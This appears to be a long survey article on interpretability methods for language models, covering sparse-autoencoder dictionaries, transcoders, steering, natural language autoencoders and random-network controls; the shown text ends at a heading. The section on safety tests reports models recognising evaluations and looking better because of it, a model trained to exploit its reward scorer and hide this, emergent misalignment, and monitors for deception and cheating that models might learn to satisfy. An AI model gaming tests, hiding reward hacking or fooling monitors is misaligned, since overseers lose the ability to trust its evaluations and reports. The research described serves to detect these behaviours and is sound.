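*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains how the classifier yields a direction. After each round of training, the researchers measure which directions in activation space change the classifier's output most, and give these more weight in the next round. The direction with the most influence at the end becomes the concept's direction at that layer. To steer the model, they add a multiple of each layer's direction to every token's activation at that layer, choosing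 the multiple separately for each concept and model.

The study tests whether a direction found the same way has the intended effect in models of different sizes. The researchers fixed the list at 512 concepts and supplied the labels, so the study can't show that larger models have more concepts or that their concepts are easier to find without labels. The "newer and larger" models also differ in both age and size, so either could explain a difference in results. And a more capable model may write a more convincing answer in the voice of someone afraid of marriage even if it doesn't represent the fear more cleanly.

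The result also depends on details of the method. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 512 concepts and the same way of judging success. Each prompt in Llama's chat format ends with four tokens: a marker that opens the reply's header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The *Science* study took its activations from the closing marker. The table gives the share of concepts that Davarmanesh and colleagues steered successfully with activations from other tokens.

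| Concepts | Opening marker | Closing marker, as in *Science* | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

For the last column, the researchers picked, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens drew most on the added instruction. They measured this with the transformer's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They also trained the classifier to predict this amount of attention instead of a yes-or-no label, and steered only the layers where attention to the instruction was significantly high. With these changes, they steered about 95 per cent of the concepts.

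The improved method raised the score from 49 to 95 per cent on the same model. Someone who had used only the first method would have concluded that Llama 3.1 8B had no usable direction for most fears. If the closing marker suits larger models better, that alone would make them look more steerable. The improved method also brings an 8-billion-parameter model so close to the benchmark's maximum that a larger model can hardly score higher.

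Other comparisons that used the same method on both sizes of model found modest differences or none. *Aggregate and conquer* tested how well classifiers can read labelled concepts from the activations of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The best of eight classifiers scored 0.815 on the smaller model and 0.850 on the larger for harmful requests, 0.729 and 0.754 for toxic chat, and 0.890 and 0.909 for truthfulness. The larger model scored higher each time, but by less than 0.04, and it was also a later version (3.3 rather than 3.1). *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared four steering methods on models of the same two sizes and versions, and reported consistent patterns across both.

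### How well people can read single units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine image models by asking people directly. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, designed almost a decade earlier, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images.

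They had reasons to expect larger models to do better. Models trained on more images make decisions more like people's, which might mean they rely on features people recognise. A larger model also has more units to spread its features over, so it might need less superposition, as Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks suggested.

The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model. In a typical image model, a unit is a channel, a detector that the network applies across the whole picture. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

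When the examples were real photographs, people scored about 80 per cent on all nine models. Neither the number of parameters nor the number of training images made a practical difference, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but the more accurate models did not have more readable units. With synthetic images, which the researchers generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, people scored lower on every model, and their scores tended to fall as the models' classification accuracy rose.

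The 80 per cent figure also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most and least activating ones in the test set. When the researchers chose less extreme images, scores fell sharply. The automated scores for dictionary entries have the same weakness.

The nine models differed in design as well as size, so differences in their results may not be due to size alone. The comparison of training sets is better controlled, because two of the designs were each trained on both 1 million and 400 million images. Researchers have since retrained image models at many sizes. Even the largest model in the 2023 test was small by current standards, with fewer parameters than the smallest GPT-2.

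The results from the toy networks and the image models may be compatible, because a larger image model may use its extra units for new features. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested units one at a time. If a model stores its concepts along directions that involve many units, those directions could grow in number or move further apart without making any single unit easier to interpret.

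## Flagship models since 2025

The 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 each covered a single layer. Since then, researchers have described new dictionaries for three large models or model families in some detail. Anthropic built one that spans every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Google DeepMind released a large collection for its Gemma 3 models, documented by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) in *Gemma Scope 2*. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the engineering behind a dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

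Kimi K2 Thinking was the only flagship among these models. Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model, and Gemma is a family of small open models that Google offers alongside its flagship line, Gemini.

| Model | Published | Dictionary entries | Layers covered | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer research model | March 2025 | 10 million in total | All | 11.5% error, 88 entries active per token |
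| Claude 3.5 Haiku | March 2025 | 30 million in total | All | 21.7% error, 235 entries active per token |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | Up to 262,000 per layer, and up to 1 million at four layers | All | Curves of error against number of active entries |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 or later | Unpublished | One | None |

### Cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation, so its entries can show what a layer represents but not how the model computed it. To study the computation, Anthropic's team used a transcoder, which takes the same input from the residual stream as a layer's neurons and learns to predict their output, also using a few entries from a large dictionary. In the cross-layer version, an entry reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted neuron outputs of that layer and every later one.

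For layer 3, for example, the calculation is

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, E₃ holds the encoder weights, and a₃ is the list of entry activations. ŷ₃ is the predicted output of layer 3's neurons, and D₁₃ holds the directions that layer 1's entries add at layer 3. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold learned for that entry and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong activations.

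Letting entries write to many layers makes explanations shorter. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen entries activated more Copenhagen entries. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with entries in the first layer. But in the longer version, Copenhagen entries also activated a Denmark entry, and the two then reinforced each other. The shorter version omits this, which is a fault if the model really works that way. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tested for this kind of error on a small logic network whose workings were known. The transcoder represented a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps that gave the same answers, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

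The team can then run a model with its neurons replaced by entries. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

To study a single prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues add back the error at each layer and freeze the attention weights at the values the original model used. The output then matches the original exactly. With attention frozen, each entry's input is the sum of contributions from earlier entries, the prompt's tokens and the errors. An earlier entry contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If a Texas entry receives 3 from a Dallas entry, 1 from an entry for states and −0.5 from an error, its input is 3.5. The team draws these contributions as a network of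 arrows called an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the entries and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

Haiku's dictionary had three times as many entries as the 18-layer model's and used more of them per token, yet its error was almost twice as high. This fits OpenAI's finding that larger models need larger dictionaries. The errors for Haiku and the 18-layer model measure how well the entries predict the neurons' output, so they can't be compared with the errors for Sonnet and GPT-4, which measure how well the entries reproduce the residual stream.

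### A rhyme planned in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Dallas entries activated Texas entries, which combined with entries for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers then turned down the Texas entries in Haiku itself and turned on California entries found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The earlier test on Sonnet only removed such entries. Swapping one state for another is stronger evidence that the model uses the state as a step in its reasoning.

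Next they asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's second line ended with "starving rabbit". It seemed to plan the rhyme in advance, since entries for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers turned these entries down and turned up an entry for "green", the last word changed only if they did so at the line break. They found entries for planned words in about half the poems they studied. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked an entry for the word it planned.

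Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Some of the failures occur because the graphs hold attention fixed. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to an entry that was active next to option B. It did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depends on which tokens the model attends to. Haiku also refused a request written in scrambled spelling, but nearly all the activity on the scrambled words was error, so the team could not trace the source of the refusal.

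The dictionary also divides concepts more finely than people do. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no entry that was active on all of them. Entries also became narrower as the dictionary grew. The researchers therefore group similar entries by hand, and the "Texas" in the Dallas graph is one of these groups. This makes the graphs good evidence that Haiku computes with a concept of Texas, but weaker evidence that one entry corresponds to one concept. Labels were sometimes wrong too. While studying addition, the team labeled one entry as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

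This work provides some evidence that larger models represent concepts more abstractly. Anthropic reports that the proportion of entries shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, but this compares only two models.

### Every layer of Gemma 3

Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and a chat version. For every layer, Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the neurons' output and the attention output, each in two dictionary sizes and at two levels of sparsity. The largest model has 62 layers, so each of its versions has 744 of these autoencoders, not counting the transcoders. At four layers the team also tried other dictionary sizes, up to a million entries for the residual stream.

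Dictionaries of 262,000 entries at each of 62 layers contain about 16 million residual-stream entries in total, but this is not a count of concepts, because many entries repeat from layer to layer. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from several layers as a starting point for a multi-layer one, they found entries from different layers for nearly the same concept. To reduce this repetition, they started with the earliest layer and, for each entry they chose, excluded the most similar entries in later layers.

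Cross-layer transcoders need many more parameters per entry, because each entry has a separate output direction for each later layer. In a model with 62 layers, that is more than 30 directions per entry on average. The team released these transcoders, with at most 512,000 entries each, only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. According to Endigest, an automatic summary of Google's announcement, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

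They also tried to reduce absorption, a fault in which a specific entry takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. An entry for American cities, for example, can then fail to activate for New York and Los Angeles. They used Matryoshka training, which requires smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own and so makes those portions more likely to keep general concepts.

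McDougall and colleagues found that larger dictionaries and those with more active entries reconstructed activations better but scored about the same on automated interpretability. In their version of the interpretability test, a language model explained an entry and then used the explanation to pick out the texts on which the entry fires.

### Activations from a trillion parameters

Goodfire's main problem was collecting enough data from a model too large to fit on one graphics processor. The company wanted activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. At 100 tokens a second, collecting them would take nearly a year.

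Goodfire's engineers adapted SGLang, open-source software that runs large models quickly. SGLang gains speed by combining text from unrelated requests, cutting long texts into pieces and dividing the model among eight processors. Each of these techniques makes it harder to tell which token an activation came from. The engineers read the residual stream at a point where the eight processors had already combined their results. They copied each activation to spare memory on the processor, moved it to disk in the background, and used separate records to match activations to tokens. The software only had to process existing text, which is much faster than generating new text.

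Each eight-processor machine handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten of them finished in about six hours, or 480 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that would cost about $1,400, not including training the autoencoder. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Storing the same data for all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would take about 2 petabytes.

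Goodfire says it found interesting representations and could steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it. But it did not publish the dictionary's size, its reconstruction error or the share of entries that made sense. Koriagin and colleagues measured a ratio of 1,200 different activations per entry on Llama. At that ratio, the 3 billion tokens of data would be enough for roughly 2.5 million entries, though a model as large as Kimi K2 may need more data per entry. Researchers later studied Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, through its neurons.

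### Entries in safety tests

Developers have also used dictionaries to test models before release. Behavioural tests put a model in a made-up situation and record what it does. If the model recognises the situation as a test, it may behave better than it would in real use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, was the company's first to include tests of a model's internal workings. The researchers compared Sonnet's activations at different stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that dictionary entries related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, fired more often as this training went on. Anthropic then turned these entries down during the tests. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, from the news site Transformer, Sonnet became much less likely to mention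 that it might be in a test and in some cases misbehaved more often, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

A purely behavioural test could have counted only the times when Sonnet wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic used the entries, as well as probes, to check for recognition that Sonnet did not mention. Changing the entries showed that this recognition had made some of the test results look better. The size of the effect is less certain, since earlier steering experiments on Sonnet 3 had side effects that the entries' labels did not predict.

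By 2026 Anthropic was using dictionaries of learned concepts to monitor training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an autoencoder trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its entries included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b* of the same notes describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from training and monitored them using entries for cheating on tasks, deception, distress and awareness of being tested. This lets researchers search far more transcripts than they could read, but it can find only behaviour that has an entry.

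Researchers had found that training GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI used a dictionary to look for the cause. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) summarise the method in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. The team first picked out the entries whose activations had changed most between the original model and the retrained one, then sampled answers to find out which of these entries affected the misbehaviour.

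OpenAI found several entries for what it called misaligned personas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that one of them, the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model the team examined, including some trained on bad health or legal advice instead of bad code. Steering models towards it increased misbehaviour, and steering them away reduced it. Behavioural tests had already shown that the misbehaviour spread to unrelated topics. The entry linked cases with different training data, and OpenAI could measure and adjust it.

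OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the entry whose activation had fallen most in the misaligned models. When the researchers increased its activation, misalignment scores dropped below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, and the answers stayed coherent. The entry's meaning is less clear than its effect on behaviour. GPT-5 labelled it "instructional explanatory content", based on the web pages that activated it most. The entry reminded the researchers of ChatGPT's usual tone.

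### Descriptions instead of dictionaries

In 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic has continued to work on them, and its June 2026 research update describes autoencoders that average over a whole turn of conversation. But it has also developed methods that don't use a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the output of the company's earlier tools is still complicated and takes trained researchers to interpret.

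Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give two more reasons. A dictionary can describe an activation only as a sum of entries from a fixed list, and it can have gaps that are hard to predict. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in ordinary English. The other reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds:

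reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the activation and ĥ is the second copy's reconstruction. A description has fewer than 500 tokens, so the first copy can't repeat a long text.

When the researchers started from unmodified copies of the model, the descriptions were nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. Training on the summaries alone brought explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4, and training with the reward then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Nobody labelled concepts in the activations, but the summaries influenced the style of the descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

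The team trained these systems for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a flagship model. The Opus 4.6 system had the lowest explained variance of the three but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. The training budgets differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of model sizes.

When the team repeated the rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6, the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed it to "mouse", changed related words to match, converted both versions back into activations and steered Opus with the difference, which changed the rhyme about half the time. The method also helped explain why an early version of Opus sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker, which led the team to faulty training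 examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

Anthropic also compared the new language-based method with a dictionary. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known faults in the system that scores AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. A dictionary trained on general text did not reliably help. It had an entry for one symptom, adding chocolate to recipes, but none for exploiting the scoring system. Agents using the new method could find the cause even without access to the altered model's training data. An earlier study had found that a dictionary does help in this task if its training text includes the documents that taught the model about the faults. The entry may therefore be missing because of the dictionary's training text, not because the model failed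 to represent the concept.

In tests of Opus 4.6, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and marked the response if any of their descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They marked more than 5 per cent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, they marked 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the rate was 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1 per cent in real traffic. Dubach also warns that if developers reward models for harmless-looking descriptions, the models may learn to satisfy the reader.

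The descriptions are often wrong about details. One for a text about Korean history named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. Their tool could also infer things that the activation does not contain, which is less of a risk with a sparse autoencoder's simple sums. The tool also takes a lot of computing. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took 16 processors a day and a half. The tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so the team can't apply it to every token in a long transcript.

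### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's second new method looks for words the model is ready to say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to an activation at one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand ordinary texts to get a single matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they calculate

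scores = U · norm(Jh)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and U is its output matrix. The highest scores belong to the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The calculation is cheap, as *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026), a commentary on the work, points out.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to "introspect deeply" while counting to five, the lens showed "halfway", "done" and "consciousness", none of which Sonnet wrote. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing those representations could make Sonnet behave badly in ways it otherwise had not, which agrees with the earlier result from dictionary entries.

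The lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so on its own it misses concepts that take several tokens to name. Its readings for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues say most of the model's features lie outside the space the lens covers. When they suppressed the space it does cover, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

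*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the method with the older logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to activations from earlier layers. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are far smaller than Sonnet 4.5, so the result mainly casts doubt on the claim that the new lens is a general improvement.

Neither natural language autoencoders nor the Jacobian lens adds to the evidence that models hold millions of separate concepts. A natural language autoencoder writes a paragraph and has no list of concepts to count, and the Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

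### How much of a flagship the dictionaries cover

None of these dictionaries covers every layer of a flagship model. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest, but it represents the neurons and leaves out how the model directs its attention. Gemma 3 27B has dictionaries for every layer, including the attention output, but it is small compared with Gemini. The dictionaries described above for Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Mythos Preview each cover one layer.

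What researchers find can depend on which layer they study. In the test with the altered Haiku, descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned the faulty scoring system, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the odd habits but not the reason for them. A dictionary for one layer can miss a concept that the model uses in another layer.

These developers also have not published an estimate of how complete their dictionaries are. The 21.7 per cent error for Haiku does not measure what share of its concepts have an entry. McDougall and colleagues list measuring how much dictionaries miss, and how much that matters in practice, as one of the problems still to solve.

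## Random networks and random dictionaries as controls

Much of the evidence that dictionary entries match learned concepts is that people or language models can make sense of them. In a null test, researchers apply the same method to something that contains no learned concepts and check whether the entries are still readable. If they are, readability alone does not show that the method found anything the model had learned.

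In a famous 2009 null test from neuroscience, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of comparisons and some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an equivalent for neural networks, in which a simple probe had some success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of a language model with entirely random weights.

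The same paper turns the idea into a statistical test, which applies the method to the trained network and to B randomised copies of it. If no copy scores as well as the trained network, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. The paper describes passing this test as a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well.

Researchers have run controls that randomise either the network or the dictionary. A random network shows which dictionary entries appear when the model has learned nothing, and a random dictionary shows how well a dictionary can score when its own training is restricted.

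### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the first kind of control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They released the study in January 2025 and revised it in January 2026. For each model they trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream, with 64 entries per dimension and 32 active on each token, and compared five versions of the model:

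- the trained model
- a model with random numbers in place of every weight, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its original average and variance
- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place at the input and output
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with noise as input, so that a word had a different random vector each time it occurred

The last version checks the scoring method. If a word never has the same vector twice, no description of the text can predict when an entry will fire, so the score should be no better than guessing.

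The researchers scored 100 entries from each dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each entry, then read passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens made the entry fire. The score is the chance that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The noise version scored close to 0.5, as expected. Results for the trained version and the three random ones overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for the smallest. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise version. Using ten times as much training data did not change the pattern.

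The readability score was also insensitive to the dictionary's quality. When the team shrank the dictionary for a 1-billion-parameter model to two entries per dimension, with only four active, explained variance clearly worsened but the readability scores hardly changed.

A random network isn't a useful control for measuring a model's loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations, because a random network predicts badly with or without the replacement. For the same reason, it is little help in judging experiments that change a dictionary entry and observe the model's answer, such as swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

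### Entries for single words

The random networks' entries were readable, but mostly because they were simple. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each entry responded to. They added up its activation on each token across its strongest examples and calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the total. An entry that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

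In the random networks, entropy was generally low. One entry from an untrained network fired on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. An entry from another random network fired on "Stark" in both Starkville, Mississippi, and Tony Stark. Such entries are easy to describe, but they track a word rather than its meaning. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where some entries fired on many different tokens and still had explanations that predicted their activations well.

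Entropy cannot replace the readability score, because an entry that fires on an arbitrary mixture of words also has high entropy. The noise version had consistently high entropy. The trained models stood out only when the team looked at both measures together.

The Golden Gate Bridge entry from Claude 3 Sonnet fired on the bridge's name in several scripts and on photographs of it. Nothing in a random network would connect those inputs, so the entry is better evidence of learning than a high readability score is.

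### Why random networks look sparse

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text already has sparse structure and random networks preserve it. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, nearly all zero, and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The features keep the same strengths and only their directions change, so a dictionary can recover them. The argument is only approximate for a whole transformer, because it also has nonlinear steps.

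The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. The team passed two kinds of data through a small random network. One was built from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and the other was Gaussian noise. Before the network, dictionaries could reconstruct the artificial data with much sparser activity than they needed for the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, because the noise had become easier to reconstruct sparsely. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct after passing through a random network. The researchers did not determine which explanation matters more in transformers.

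Evidence from chess fits the explanation that random networks pass on structure already present in their input. An earlier study found that dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in the way that words are. If so, a random network would have less structure to pass on.

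They do not claim that dictionaries find nothing extra in trained models. Their result is that average readability scores can't show whether they do.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, where they could check a dictionary's entries against the known features. They placed 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at once, matching the true numbers, which are unknown for a real model. A feature counted as recovered if some entry's direction had a cosine of more than 0.8 with it.

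In the easier of two settings, all the features were equally common. In the other, their frequency ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000.

| Design | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

BatchTopK differs from TopK only in fixing the average number of active entries per sample across a batch, rather than the number in each sample. Yet in the easier setting it recovered 3 of 3,200 features while explaining 67 per cent of the variance. With unequal frequencies, the three weaker designs explained about 71 per cent. Evidently, a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well from directions that are not the true ones.

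In the harder setting, BatchTopK recovered almost only the most common features, roughly those active in more than one sample in 40. On Sonnet, a concept usually got a dictionary entry once its frequency exceeded one over the number of alive entries. That rule would have predicted a cutoff near one in 3,200 here, low enough to recover a little over half of the features. TopK came fairly close to this prediction, but the other designs recovered far fewer than predicted, so a dictionary with enough entries can still miss most of the features.

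Features may interfere with one another more in the artificial data than in real activations, which would make the artificial data harder in that respect. With k active features in d dimensions, stray readings are about √(k/d), against a true signal of 1. That is about 0.45 for 20 active features in 100 dimensions, and would be about 0.26 for 160 active features in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. But nobody knows how many features are active in Gemma, and TopK's near-perfect result shows that the easier problem was solvable.

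Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent, unlike real concepts, and argue that correlations would only make the task harder. They also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with related features, where TopK again recovered features best. With 20 active entries, ranking the designs by explained variance gave the same order as ranking them by recovery. Explained variance was still a poor guide to how many features a dictionary had found, since BatchTopK explained 80 per cent of the variance with an average best cosine of only 0.32.

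### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the known answers with a comparison. They trained ordinary dictionaries alongside three restricted versions whose parts started at random:

- Frozen decoder: the entries' directions never change, and only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
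- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each entry responds to never change, and only its threshold and direction learn.

The experiments covered two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. Each dictionary had 32 entries per dimension and was trained on 500 million tokens.

The restricted dictionaries came close to the trained ones on three measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Probing measures how well the single best entry identifies a labelled concept, such as a profession or a language.

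The editing test swaps selected entries between two names. For example, it might replace some of the entries for Paris with those for Tokyo, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

But the close scores come from different restricted versions. The table shows results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma, with 160 active entries.

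| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matched the trained dictionary on everything. The frozen decoder had the best probing score of the three and the worst editing score, 0.55. That is close to no effect, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by failing on the intended fact and leaving all the others alone. The results from Gemma's later layer are hard to use for the same reason, since every version there, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing.

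Korznikov and colleagues ran each version three times and tested the differences across all layers and models. The trained dictionaries were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three runs, a difference has to be fairly large to reach significance, so the remaining comparisons do not show that the versions perform equally well.

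### What the frozen versions could still learn

The restricted dictionaries were only partly random. With its decoder frozen, the Gemma dictionary still had about 170 million trainable encoder weights. The encoder determines when an entry fires, and the entry's label depends on when it fires. So an entry could learn to fire on a real concept even though its direction was arbitrary, and a good interpretability score would then be correct.

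The frozen encoder is a stricter test of readability because training can change an entry's threshold but not the pattern it responds to. About 30 per cent of its entries scored above 0.7 for interpretability. That is a substantial number for random weights, but the trained dictionary did much better, with an average score of 0.90.

The frozen decoder's directions were not always completely random, because the researchers reported the better of two starting methods, which drew directions to match the spread of the model's real activations. With completely random directions, BatchTopK's probing score was 0.67 instead of 0.69. JumpReLU did slightly better with completely random directions, scoring 0.70, almost exactly the trained score.

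The soft-frozen version had the most freedom. Korznikov and colleagues put the chance that any of its 73,728 directions could reach a given feature at less than 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that it can't have learned the features. But its directions can still move partway towards them. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

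How the tests choose entries also matters. The probing test searches the whole dictionary for the entry that best fits a labelled concept, and the editing test uses training to select which entries to swap. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance. This multiple-comparisons problem also affects probing scores for trained dictionaries.

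Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of the method itself. A frozen dictionary trained on a real model is a test of what the scores can detect. It does not show that the model lacks features, because the model is the same in every comparison.

### Measures that separate trained from random

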